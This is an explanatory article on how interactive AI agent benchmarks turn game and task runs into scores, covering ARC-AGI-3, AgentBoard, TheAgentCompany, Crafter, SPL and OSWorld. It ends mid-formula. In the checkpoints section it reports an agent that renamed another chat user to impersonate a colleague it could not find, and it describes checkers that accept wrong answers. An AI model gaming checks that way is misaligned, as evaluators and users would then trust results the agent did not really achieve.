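# Scoring rules for interactive AI benchmarks and whether the scores reflect capability

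## From a played game to a benchmark score

An interactive benchmark tests an AI program by having it make a series of moves in a game or simulated task, then using a formula to turn the record of those moves into a score. Researchers use these tests to measure abilities that written exams measure poorly, such as finding out how an unfamiliar place works or recovering from a mistake halfway through a plan. Developers quote the results when they release a model, and readers tend to take a high score as a sign of a capable system. Whether they should depends on several decisions about how to turn moves into a score, which readers can't see from the percentage alone.

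An *agent* is an AI model together with the software that lets it act. The *harness* is the software between the model and the game. It gives the model a description of the current situation, receives the model's move, and determines what the model can remember and which tools it can use. An *environment* is one game or simulated task, often a series of levels played in order. An *action* is one move that the environment registers, so a model's internal reasoning does not count. A *run* is one attempt by an agent or a person at one environment, from the start to the finish or a cutoff.

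The harness is easy to forget, because news of a result usually names only the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, is blunt on this: anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the harness and the model working together. (Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for the separate machinery that runs and grades a whole test, which is a different thing.)

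### Why a game is harder to mark than an exam

*Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) defines a static test as a fixed set of pairs, each with a history *h* and a target answer *y*, so every model gets the same questions. In an interactive test, the next input q depends on the history so far and the model's latest response r, which the paper writes as q<sub>t+1</sub> ~ P(· | h<sub>t</sub>, r<sub>t</sub>). The paper is mostly about conversation, but the formula also applies to a maze, where an agent that walks left gets different pictures from one that walks right. No answer key covers both, so the scorer has to judge the whole path.

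An agent's path through a game contains every move in order, so it holds more information than an answer sheet. A scorer can use it to distinguish an agent that solved a level in 12 moves from one that took 300.

Some runs also end partway through, because the agent gets stuck or the tester's money runs out. A student who leaves question 2 blank can still answer question 3, but an agent that never finishes level 2 never reaches level 3, so its run gives no direct evidence about the later levels. Those levels still need a score, which is usually zero.

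There are also many ways to win. τ-Bench, a simulation of customer service in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database, allows for this by checking only the end state. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains that a task counts as solved if the conversation ends in a state equivalent to a predefined target, so very different sequences of actions can all be correct. The paper also acknowledges that this single check ignores efficiency, intermediate progress and the quality of the exchange. The target itself may also be too narrow. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task from the benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the task as written but got the customer a better result than the task's designers had in mind.

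### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of AI benchmarks and prize competitions, has published the scoring rule, reasoning and results for its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in enough detail to trace a score from start to finish. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 environments. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. Another 55 are semi-private. The foundation uses them to test models through the providers' own interfaces, with a small risk that the contents leak. It holds back the last 55 for its competition. The public games are deliberately easier, and the private games share few of their mechanics.

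At each turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, or a short sequence of such grids when something on the screen moves. It responds with one action. Each game allows some selection from five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. The game doesn't change while the agent thinks. It contains no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and no instructions. In its prompt, the foundation tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but the model has to find out what counts as winning. The human players who tested the games got no task-specific instructions either.

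Each environment has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. According to the paper, an agent needs four abilities to get through them: exploring, building a model of how the game works, deciding what to aim for, and planning and carrying out the moves.

The best of the four leading models that the foundation listed at launch scored 0.50%. By 17 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. Explaining this increase requires knowing how the score is calculated.

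### Four steps from a run to a claim

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends analysing such a score with a method from Michael Kane's work on educational and psychological tests. The analyst writes down the conclusion they want to draw from the score, then the conditions under which each step towards that conclusion holds. For an interactive benchmark, the steps are recording what happened, scoring each task, averaging the scores, and interpreting the average as a measure of capability, and each step involves a choice.

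Testers have to decide what to record about each run. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves that affect the state of the game and ignores reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model. An agent that deliberates for an hour before each move therefore gets the same record as one that replies at once, if they make the same moves. A benchmark that logged time or money would record the two runs differently. Testers also have to choose between recording what an agent reports and what it brought about. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but testers should check whether a reservation exists in the database.

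**Scoring.** Now a rule turns each record into a number. Suppose that a game has five levels. An agent finishes the first four, using exactly twice as many actions on each as the *human baseline*, the human result against which the benchmark compares it. It never finishes the fifth. Three rules give three scores:

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only whole games count | the fifth level is missing | 0% |
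| Share of levels finished | 4 / 5 | 80% |
| RHAE, the rule of ARC-AGI-3 | 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) | 16.7% |

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, RHAE (Relative Human Action Efficiency) squares the ratio of human actions to agent actions on each level and gives later levels more weight. Here the agent took twice as many actions as the human, so each of the four levels it finished earns (1/2)² = 0.25. Those levels carry 10 of the 15 units of weight, so the weighting alone would lower the score from 80% to 66.7%. The penalty for extra actions causes most of the drop. Without squaring, the ratio would lower the score to 33.3%, and squaring it lowers the score to 16.7%.

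The agent is the same in all three rows, but someone who saw only the 0% would think it could not play at all, and someone who saw only the 80% would think it had nearly mastered the game. Each rule suits a different purpose. The first is right for a task like moving a company's accounts to a new system, where completing four fifths of the work might well be worth nothing. The second is more useful to a developer who wants to know where the agent gets stuck. RHAE suits a claim about how quickly the agent learns, which is the claim that ARC-AGI-3 makes.

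**Averaging.** ARC-AGI-3 takes the plain mean over environments, so every game counts equally regardless of difficulty. Other benchmarks could weight their tasks by difficulty or economic value. Testers also choose how many times to run an agent, since it may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The mean also shows little about how scores vary across games. An agent that averages 50% may have scored 100% on half the games and 0% on the rest, or about 50% on all of them.

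The steps up to this point are arithmetic on a record, so anyone with the same record and rules would get the same number. The last step, interpreting that number, is a different kind of task. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) advises evaluators to decide first whether their claim concerns a criterion or a construct. A *criterion* is an outcome that evaluators want to predict and can measure separately. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of an employer who does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but uses a block test because its score may predict something the employer does care about. A *construct* is an attribute that nobody observes directly but that people suppose underlies the performance, such as anxiety or intelligence. "This agent will finish most new games of this type" is a claim about a criterion, and more games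 would settle it. "This agent is efficient at learning new skills" is a claim about a construct, which more games of the same type would help to test but could not settle alone.

### The capability behind the number

ARC-AGI-3 makes the second sort of claim. Its construct comes from François Chollet, the designer of the series, whose *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes skill from intelligence. Developers can give a system skill at any task they know in advance, either by building in knowledge of the task or by training on unlimited examples of it, so that skill is little evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar task. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it knows at the start), its experience (how much practice it gets), and how far the tasks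 differ from that practice.

The last of these, the task's generalisation difficulty, is defined as H(S | T) / H(S), where T is the shortest program that performs optimally in training and S is the shortest program that performs well enough in the evaluation. H(S) is the length of the shortest description of S, and H(S | T) is that length when T is already given. The ratio is 0 if T already performs well enough in the evaluation, and it rises towards 1 as the evaluation demands more that T does not contain. Chollet offered all this as a working definition and denied that it was the "one true" one.

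ARC-AGI-3 does not calculate these quantities. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper makes what it calls an "opinionated decision" to combine data, time, compute and risk into one measure, the number of actions an agent needs in a game it is playing for the first time. This count includes the moves spent learning the rules as well as those spent carrying out a plan, so it is a fair stand-in for experience within the game. Priors and generalisation difficulty affect the score only through the design of the games. The developers restricted the games to what psychologists call Core Knowledge, the expectations about objects, space and purposeful agents that people seem to have from birth. They also tried to make every game unlike the others. One of their checks, which resembles Chollet's ratio, treats two games as probably too similar if a single program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate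 solutions combined.

In 2019 Chollet wrote that nobody should use a test of this kind on AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. Frontier language models plainly have more, because they have trained on a large part of the written record. The action count can therefore measure learning efficiency only if the games are designed so that this extra knowledge helps little.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl developed the idea for psychological tests of traits that no single observation can confirm. They give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test could be measuring proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further evidence is needed to tell which. For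 example, a high correlation with an established anxiety scale and almost none with career aims would support the anxiety interpretation. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the same standard to language models, and treats it as most important when a benchmark claims to test something as abstract as "reasoning".

Samuel Messick argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test itself. The same ARC-AGI-3 result can be good evidence that an agent solves short, unfamiliar puzzles but poor evidence that it could learn a new job. Messick describes two ways an interpretation can fail.

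One is *construct underrepresentation*, which means the test leaves out important parts of the construct. Efficiency at acquiring new skills surely includes skills for situations where chance plays a part and nobody has defined success. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports one of the first near-perfect results, acknowledges that the games have deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

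The other is *construct-irrelevant variance*, where scores change for reasons unrelated to the construct. Scores can fall, as when poor readers who know the history fail a history exam because its prose is difficult, or rise, as when a pupil already knows the passage in a reading test. AI models are very prone to inflated scores of this kind because they are trained on so much text. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives an example from the previous benchmark in the series, which presents grids to the model as arrays of integers. In its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the integers to the right colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither the colour code nor the name of the benchmark. The foundation concluded that the model's training data had contained a lot of ARC material.

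A score can still be useful despite this sort of contamination. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) built a price index for AI services on a capability estimate from ten benchmarks, and audited that estimate with Kane's method. Six of the nine benchmarks it could check worked differently for models from different release years, as would be expected if some of the models had seen the material. The paper therefore concluded that its own scores failed the test of whether they reflect the capability they are meant to measure. The combined estimate still rose with release date and tracked two outside measures.

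What counts as irrelevant is often open to dispute. Messick's example is the ability to communicate mathematical ideas, which is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of what a test of broader "mathematical power" should measure. The same problem arises in ARC-AGI-3, where a single frame contains 4,096 cells and a plain running history of frames soon fills a model's context window. An agent that loses its history forgets what it has learned about the game and wastes moves. Those wasted moves are noise from the harness if the construct is how efficiently the model learns from what is in front of it. But if the construct is how well a system copes in an unfamiliar environment without outside help, the test should also measure how well it keeps track of its own past, and the low score reflects a real weakness.

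## Partial credit for unfinished tasks

A benchmark that counts only finished tasks records only whether the agent finished each one. That may be enough for a two-minute task, but it discards most of the record of a thirty-step task, because an agent that goes wrong at step 29 gets the same zero as one that goes wrong at step 2.

All-or-nothing scoring loses the most information when most agents fail. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on nine kinds of task, from household chores in a text simulation to online shopping. Llama2-13b finished 2.1% of the tasks and Mistral-7b finished 3.9%, so they look about equally weak. But on average Llama2-13b got 18.9% of the way through a task and Mistral-7b got 24.6%, which suggests that Mistral-7b was the better agent.

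All-or-nothing scoring shrinks the differences between weak agents and enlarges those between strong ones. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and an agent gets each one right independently with probability p. It then finishes the task with probability p<sup>20</sup>, which is about 1% for p = 0.8, 12% for p = 0.9, and 82% for p = 0.99.

### Steady improvement that looks like a jump

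The same arithmetic can mislead people who track progress. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) sorted the tasks in BIG-Bench, a set of more than 200 tests for language models, by whether performance rose smoothly with model size or stayed near chance up to some size and then rose sharply. Such jumps worried safety researchers because a dangerous ability might appear just as suddenly.

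In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed that many of the jumps came from the scoring. In their model, the error on each token (a word fragment or a digit) falls smoothly as a model family grows. A model with N parameters gets a token right with probability p = exp(−(N/c)<sup>α</sup>), where c is a positive constant and α is negative. If the answer has L tokens and the scoring rule requires all of them to be right, accuracy is roughly p<sup>L</sup>. If the rule counts wrong tokens instead, the expected count is roughly L(1 − p). For a five-digit sum, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 takes accuracy from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the number of wrong digits falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not really independent, but the model's curves match the published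 ones in shape.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports tests of four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to correct the answer, scores improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test questions, because a small test cannot distinguish an accuracy of a fraction of a percent from zero. With enough questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

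"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" relies mostly on published results for its analysis of BIG-Bench. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of a sudden jump in performance as models got larger. In a hand-annotated list, more than 92% of the claimed jumps came from multiple-choice grade and exact match with the target text, which both score an answer as either 1 or 0. The researchers also produced jumps deliberately. Small image-reconstruction networks improved smoothly on squared error, but seemed to gain an ability suddenly when the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a cutoff.

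Later work has found some real jumps, which Schaeffer and colleagues had not ruled out. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and scored them on two multiple-choice exams, using accuracy and two continuous measures. All three measures showed a sudden improvement once the training loss fell below a certain threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and some translation tasks among those that still show a jump when the metric is changed. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found abrupt changes at the same point in several continuous measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not others.

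Whichever side of this dispute is right, a 1% success rate on long agent tasks is poor evidence that success is far away, because a modest gain in reliability per step can multiply the success rate. A partial score on the same runs might have given some warning of such a jump.

### Checkpoints

The most common form of partial credit is a list of things to tick off. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built a simulated software firm with 175 tasks, in which an agent browses internal websites, writes code and messages simulated colleagues. Each task has several checkpoints, and each checkpoint carries points according to its importance. The score for a task is

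S<sub>partial</sub> = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × S<sub>full</sub>,

where S<sub>full</sub> is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. Half the credit therefore depends on finishing. With ten equal checkpoints, an agent that passes nine earns 45%, and the tenth lifts it from 45% to 100%.

The best model in the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% under this formula. These two figures imply that it earned about 48% of all the points available, and about 26% of the points on the tasks it failed. The 39.3% combines how much of the work it did with how often it finished, so a reader also needs the success rate to separate the two.

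Xu and colleagues chose the blend to reward finished work strongly, which makes sense for work that is worthless until complete. But it can also underrate a capable agent. Suppose one agent passes nine of ten checkpoints on every task, while another finishes half the tasks and passes no checkpoints on the rest. The first scores 45% and the second 50%. An employer who wants to hand over work without checking it should prefer the second agent, but one whose staff check everything anyway would probably get more from the first. The first agent has also shown competence across the whole range of tasks, which matters if the benchmark is meant to measure breadth of skill.

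A worse problem arises when the list of checkpoints assumes a particular route. Most of TheAgentCompany's grading programs inspect the end state, but some inspect the agent's browsing history or sequence of actions. In a hypothetical task with ten equal checkpoints, nine might test whether the agent visited pages the designer expected it to visit, and one might test the result. An agent that found the right answer by a shorter route that skips those pages would pass only one checkpoint. It would earn half of a tenth, or 5%, for a task it had completed.

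There are still good reasons to check the steps an agent takes. In one run, an agent could not find the colleague it was supposed to question on the company's chat system, so it renamed another user to match. A checker that tested only whether the agent had messaged someone with that name could have passed it.

### Progress rate

AgentBoard follows an agent's progress move by move. After t moves the *progress rate* r<sub>t</sub> is the best match with the goal that the agent has achieved so far:

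r<sub>t</sub> = max<sub>0 ≤ i ≤ t</sub> f(s<sub>i</sub>, g).

Here s<sub>i</sub> is the state of the environment after move i, g is the goal, and f measures their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. This works for a spreadsheet, where a program can compare the agent's cells with the correct ones. For tasks without such a natural measure, Ma and colleagues split the goal into K subgoals and replaced f with the share of subgoals the agent had reached, (1/K) Σ f(s<sub>i</sub>, g<sub>k</sub>), where each term is 0 or 1.

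An agent's progress rate is the highest fraction of a task's subgoals that it has met at any step, so it keeps credit for progress that it later undoes. For example, the task of cleaning an egg and putting it in the microwave has four subgoals: open the fridge, take the egg, clean it at the sink, and put it in the microwave. An agent that has only opened the fridge has a progress rate of 0.25.

The list again allows for only one route. If there were also an egg on the worktop, an agent that used it would never open the fridge and would lose a quarter of the credit. Ma and colleagues dealt with this by editing about 5% of the problems so that each goal had only one sequence of subgoals, though an agent can still take detours between them. This makes the score fairer, but it also removes shortcuts from the test, and noticing shortcuts is surely part of an agent's capability. In the database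 tasks, they accepted a correct answer only if the agent had looked it up, and they chose questions that the models could not answer from memory.

To check the progress rate, four of the authors rated 60 runs for each of eight tasks without seeing the automatic scores. Their average ratings correlated with the progress rate at above 0.95 on every task, which is good evidence that the formula captures what people mean by getting further. However, the raters shared the designers' idea of how each task should be completed, and the check doesn't establish that an agent with a high progress rate is close to being able to finish.

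Progress and success can also rank agents differently. CodeLlama-34b averaged 30.0% progress and 7.6% success, while the smaller CodeLlama-13b averaged 25.8% progress and 10.0% success. The paper attributes this to the larger model often failing to issue the "finish" command in tasks that involved tools. If the benchmark is meant to measure skill at the task itself, the success rate understates the larger model's skill. But failing to submit the work is a real fault for someone who wants to use the model unattended.

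### Progress estimated from human games

Some games are so long that nobody could write a sensible list of equal steps. NetHack is a dungeon game that takes people years to master, and a win can take hundreds of thousands of moves. Its built-in score is a poor guide, since a winner may have a few hundred thousand points or several million. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, a benchmark made up of six games, therefore measured progress with records of human play. For each dungeon level (how deep the player has gone) and each experience level (how strong the character has become), they calculated how often people who got that far went on to win. An agent's progress is

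max[ P(human wins | dungeon level reached), P(human wins | experience level reached) ],

with the starting position set to 0% and a win to 100%.

This gives a point of progress a clear meaning, which a checkpoint list lacks, but it gives very little credit for early progress. The best model, o1-preview, averaged 1.57% over five runs, and several models got exactly zero. The best single run, by Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. That model averaged 0.48% over its five runs, so its best run can have earned at most 2.4%. An agent could learn a great deal about surviving the early dungeon and gain only a point or two. The score is a fair measure of how close an agent is to winning, but it is much too harsh as a measure of whether the agent has begun to learn the game.

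In the human records, players who reach a given depth have usually picked up equipment and experience on the way, which also affect their chance of winning. An agent that runs straight for the stairs gets the same credit for depth, because the formula takes the higher of the two figures. An agent that stays near the surface and gathers good equipment gets little credit until that preparation helps it progress, although it may be the better player.

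### The geometric mean

Crafter is a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft with 22 achievements, from collecting wood to finding a diamond. Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, scored it by how often an agent unlocks each achievement, and wanted rare, hard achievements to count for more than further polish on easy ones. If s<sub>i</sub> is the percentage of episodes (complete games) in which the agent unlocks achievement i at least once, and N is the number of achievements, the score is

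S = exp[ (1/N) Σ ln(1 + s<sub>i</sub>) ] − 1.

The score is a geometric mean, with 1 added to each percentage rate so that a single zero does not make the whole score zero. Collecting a diamond in 1% of episodes instead of 0% adds ln(2/1) = 0.69 to the sum of logarithms. Collecting wood in 95% instead of 90% adds ln(96/91) = 0.05, about a thirteenth as much.

Suppose there were only four achievements. One agent always unlocks two of them and never the others, so its score is √101 − 1, or about 9%. Another unlocks each of the four in a quarter of its episodes and scores 25%. The ordinary average puts them the other way round. Something similar happens with two real agents in Hafner's results, trained with the standard learning methods Rainbow and PPO:

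| Agent | Ordinary average of success rates | Crafter score |
|---|---|---|
| Always unlocks two of four | 50% | 9% |
| Unlocks each of four a quarter of the time | 25% | 25% |
| Rainbow, 22 achievements | 23.5% | 4.3% |
| PPO, 22 achievements | 21.1% | 4.6% |

Rainbow was better at collecting saplings and fighting zombies, while PPO more often made wooden tools and sometimes mined stone. Their Crafter scores differ by only about as much as scores vary between training runs, so the change in their ranking is weak evidence by itself.

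The right ranking depends on what the score is used to claim. Hafner wants to measure the range of things an agent can do, and the agent that has managed all four achievements has shown a wider range, even if it is unreliable. The ordinary average is better for claims about dependable output. The agent with two certain achievements unlocks two per episode, while the other unlocks one on average. A company choosing a warehouse robot would want the more reliable agent, which the Crafter score would rank far too low.

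The formula requires the rates as percentages. With fractions between 0 and 1, the first agent would score 41% and the second 25%, which reverses the order again. Hafner counts every episode in a training budget of one million moves, including those from before the agent had learned anything. An agent that learns late but becomes highly skilled therefore gets a low score, so the score suits claims about how quickly an agent learns rather than about its final ability.

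*CrafterDojo* (2025) still uses this formula, while BALROG scores the same game by the share of achievements unlocked, so the two kinds of score can't be compared directly. GPT-4o scores 33.1% in BALROG. DreamerV2, the best trained agent in Hafner's paper, scores only 10.0% under the formula, but the ordinary average of its success rates is 35.6%.

### Points without the ability to finish

All these rules can also overrate an agent when the early steps are easy and the late ones hard. On WebShop, the online-shopping task in AgentBoard, for example, Lemur-70b averaged 71.8% progress but bought the right product only 11.6% of the time. GPT-4 averaged 76.5% progress and succeeded 39.0% of the time. Their progress scores are almost equal, though GPT-4 succeeded more than three times as often. Llama2-70b succeeded slightly more often than Lemur-70b, at 13.1%, but averaged only 53.6% progress.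 Most of the credit in this task evidently comes from getting close to the requested product, which nearly every model could do.

Crafter also awards points that an agent can earn by pressing random keys. A random agent unlocked the achievement for waking up in 93.6% of its episodes, compared with 73% for human experts. Crafter limits the effect of such points by taking the geometric mean of success rates across achievements, which gives the random agent a score of 1.6%, whereas an ordinary average would give it about 10%.

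The reserved half in TheAgentCompany's formula serves the same purpose. If nine checkpoints are routine and all the difficulty is in the tenth, scoring by the share of points earned would give 90% to an agent that cannot do the hard part. The formula reduces this to 45%, but it gives the same score to an agent that does the hard part and fails a routine checkpoint. A formula based only on the number of points cannot distinguish these two agents, so someone has to look at which checkpoint each one failed.

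### What recent benchmarks do

Benchmarks in 2026 usually report partial credit next to the success rate but treat the success rate as the main result. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim across several applications, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Its predecessor scored tasks only as pass or fail, which the paper calls too coarse for work of this length. In the new version, a program checks the final state against an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task, in no fixed order, so an agent can take any route. Unlike AgentBoard's maximum, this method gives no credit for work that the agent later spoils.

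The best agent in the paper, running Claude Opus 4.8, finished 20.6% of the tasks, with an average partial score of 54.8%. On the longest tasks, completion fell almost to zero while partial scores stayed high. This gap arose partly because agents handled individual operations well but forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived partway through, and spent less than 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own mistakes. The partial scores therefore reflect real skill at the parts of office work, though that skill seldom produced a finished job.

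*OSWorld 2.0* also reports a search for checkers that would accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. In one example of the first error, a task asks for the shortest walking route but the checker tests only the waypoints, so a driving route would earn credit. Where a rigid checker would reject a correct answer over harmless formatting differences, the designers loosened the check, tightened the instructions or dropped the task.

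*WebArena-Pro* (2026), which tests agents on websites, gives partial credit for the share of checkpoints passed, but failing a checkpoint also fails every checkpoint that depends on it. In a task with five independent checkpoints, one failure gives a score of 80%. If each checkpoint depends on the one before, failing the first gives a score of zero. This rule stops an agent from earning points for later steps that rest on a mistake, but an early checkpoint wrongly marked as failed can erase credit for a lot of sound work. *TextQuests*, a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety built from text adventures, counts only objectives that are necessary for finishing the game. This removes the problem of shortcuts, provided the designers have correctly identified the necessary objectives.

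Other benchmarks rely more on a judge. In *MCP-Bench* (2025), which tests how well agents use external tools, a language model scores agents by the share of requirements they meet, so meeting 12 out of 20 earns 6 points out of 10. *AgencyBench* (2026) also begins with a score from 0 to 10, given by a program or a model, but then counts a task as passed if the score reaches 60%. If an agent's score on every task rises from 59% to 60%, its pass rate goes from zero to 100%. The threshold brings back the sudden jumps that Schaeffer and colleagues described, and it means an agent can pass every task while leaving two fifths of the work undone.

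ARC-AGI-3 gives later levels more weight, which limits how much an agent can score from the easy early ones, but it gives no partial credit for an unfinished level. An agent that stops one move short of completing a level scores zero for it, the same as an agent that never worked out the goal.

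## Efficiency weighting and the ARC-AGI-3 formula

Efficiency weighting gives less credit for a finished task if the agent used more actions, time or money. This distinguishes between agents that succeed, while partial credit helps to distinguish between agents that fail. The ARC-AGI-3 rule adapts one that robotics researchers proposed in 2018 for robots navigating buildings.

### Success weighted by Path Length

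Suppose that two robots have to find the refrigerator in a house that neither has seen before. One drives almost straight to it, and the other gets there after touring the bedrooms. Both succeed, but the first is clearly the better navigator. A working group of researchers wanted one number that would reflect both success and directness, and that every team could use. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed Success weighted by Path Length (SPL):

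SPL = (1/N) Σ S<sub>i</sub> × ℓ<sub>i</sub> / max(p<sub>i</sub>, ℓ<sub>i</sub>).

Here N is the number of test episodes, S<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the robot succeeded in episode i and 0 if it failed, p<sub>i</sub> is the distance it travelled, and ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the length of the shortest route. A robot that takes the shortest route scores 1 for the episode, and one that travels twice as far scores 0.5. A robot can travel slightly less than ℓ<sub>i</sub> because it succeeds if it stops close enough to the goal, so the maximum in the denominator keeps the score from going above 1. The robot must also signal that it has finished, because Anderson and colleagues did not want to reward one that stumbled on the goal without recognising it.

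A robot that succeeds half the time, always by the shortest route, has the same SPL, 0.5, as one that always succeeds but travels twice as far as it needs to. Most owners would prefer the second. Anderson and colleagues expected 0.5 to be a good score in a reasonably complex, unfamiliar building, so good robots were likely to get scores that are ambiguous in this way. They encouraged researchers to report other measures, such as energy use and the spread of path ratios, which would distinguish these two robots.

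SPL became a standard measure, and *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still calls it a key metric. But specialists soon recognised its faults, which Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues described for a wider audience in *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020). One fault, again, is that unfinished tasks get no credit, so a robot that crosses 30 metres of a building and stops just outside the success radius scores zero, the same as one that never moved.

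This also makes scores noisy. Suppose that a robot always drives nearly the same route, with a path ratio of 0.9, but stops outside the radius half the time because of small motor errors. Each episode then scores either 0.9 or 0, which gives a standard deviation of 0.45. Researchers can't safely compare scores between sets of buildings either, because a two-metre detour reduces the score to 0.5 on a two-metre route but only to 0.91 on a 20-metre route.

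SPL also ignores turning on the spot, because it counts only distance. A robot can turn a full circle to survey the room before every move without lowering its score. Batra and colleagues saw some merit in this, since distance doesn't depend on which actions a robot has, so it allows comparisons between different robots. They recommended keeping SPL until researchers agreed on something better.

Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, objected that the shortest route is often not the fastest. Their alternative, SCT, replaces distance with time:

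SCT = S × T / max(C, T),

where C is the time the robot took and T is the shortest time in which a robot that moves in that way could have reached the goal. They tested two control programs on a small robot in a real apartment, over two routes with three trials each. One program made the robot stop whenever it turned, while the other let it steer as it drove. The steering robot took 48 seconds on average and the stopping robot 74. The steering robot's curves made its path slightly longer, however, so its SPL was lower, at 89 out of 100 against 91. Its SCT was 57 against 37.

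Twelve runs are too few to conclude much from a two-point gap in SPL, but the same pattern was clearer in simulation. On routes that every agent finished, the stopping agents scored about 95 on SPL and the faster steering agents about 90.

SCT is harder to calculate because someone has to work out the fastest possible time. Yokoyama and colleagues wrote a route-planning algorithm for this. *Waypoint Models for Instruction-guided Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2021) had to adapt it to a robot that turns on the spot and to buildings with several floors. If T is set separately for each robot, as the best time its own way of moving allows, a clumsy robot that drives perfectly scores 100. Yokoyama and colleagues avoided this by using the steering robot's best time as T for both robots.

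Another variant, Success weighted by Number of Actions, measures efficiency by counting every action, including turns on the spot. It is the closest of these rules to the one in ARC-AGI-3.

### Actions, time, tokens or money

The number of actions is the easiest measure of efficiency to record, because it is in the log of every run and doesn't depend on the computer's speed or the provider's prices. But measurements of computer-use agents, which operate ordinary desktop programs through the mouse and keyboard, show that this number may have little to do with how much work an agent did.

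*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two such agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, the predecessor of OSWorld 2.0. One task was to create a user account with access to a single folder. Agent S2 finished it in 50 steps and GTA1 in 54, so they look nearly equal by step count. But Agent S2 took more than 40 minutes, and GTA1 took almost twice as long. At every step, GTA1 uses a large model to generate several candidate actions and then uses a model to choose among them.

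Across the 39 tasks, carrying out the actions took 1.6% of Agent S2's time and 0.7% of GTA1's. Calls to large models for planning and checking took most of the rest. Later steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the agent sent the model a record of everything it had done so far.

Someone waiting for a result cares how long the agent takes. One agent took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, which Abhyankar and colleagues estimate would take a person with basic computer skills less than 30 seconds. Speed is also becoming more useful for comparing agents because, as the speed benchmark *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes, above-human success rates on OSWorld-Verified have been reported for several recent models. But time has a drawback as a measure of capability because it depends on the hardware and on how the provider runs the model. For example, the same agent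 makes the same decisions but finishes sooner if the provider reuses stored computation for the repeated part of a prompt.

Counting tokens removes the effect of server speed, but a token does not represent a fixed amount of work. GTA1 used OpenAI's o3 to plan and a much smaller model to find where to click on the screen. At the prices Abhyankar and colleagues used, a million prompt tokens cost $2 for o3 and $0.30 for the smaller model, and a million output tokens from o3 cost $8.

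Monetary cost puts all of these on one scale and is what buyers care about. But a price cut would raise an agent's efficiency without changing what the agent can do. Adding up the cost is also error-prone. *OSWorld-Human* gives GTA1's average cost as $2.43 per task, but its own breakdown of token charges comes to about $307 for the 39 tasks, or nearly $8 each.

For their scoring rule, Abhyankar and colleagues chose steps after all, as a rough stand-in for time. Two graduate students worked out the fewest steps a person would need for each task. The first part of the rule resembles SPL:

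WES<sup>+</sup> = (1/n) Σ r<sub>t</sub> × (human steps / agent steps),

where n is the number of tasks and r<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the agent finished task t and 0 otherwise. The full Weighted Efficiency Score then charges for steps wasted on failures:

WES = WES<sup>+</sup> × (1 − F/M),

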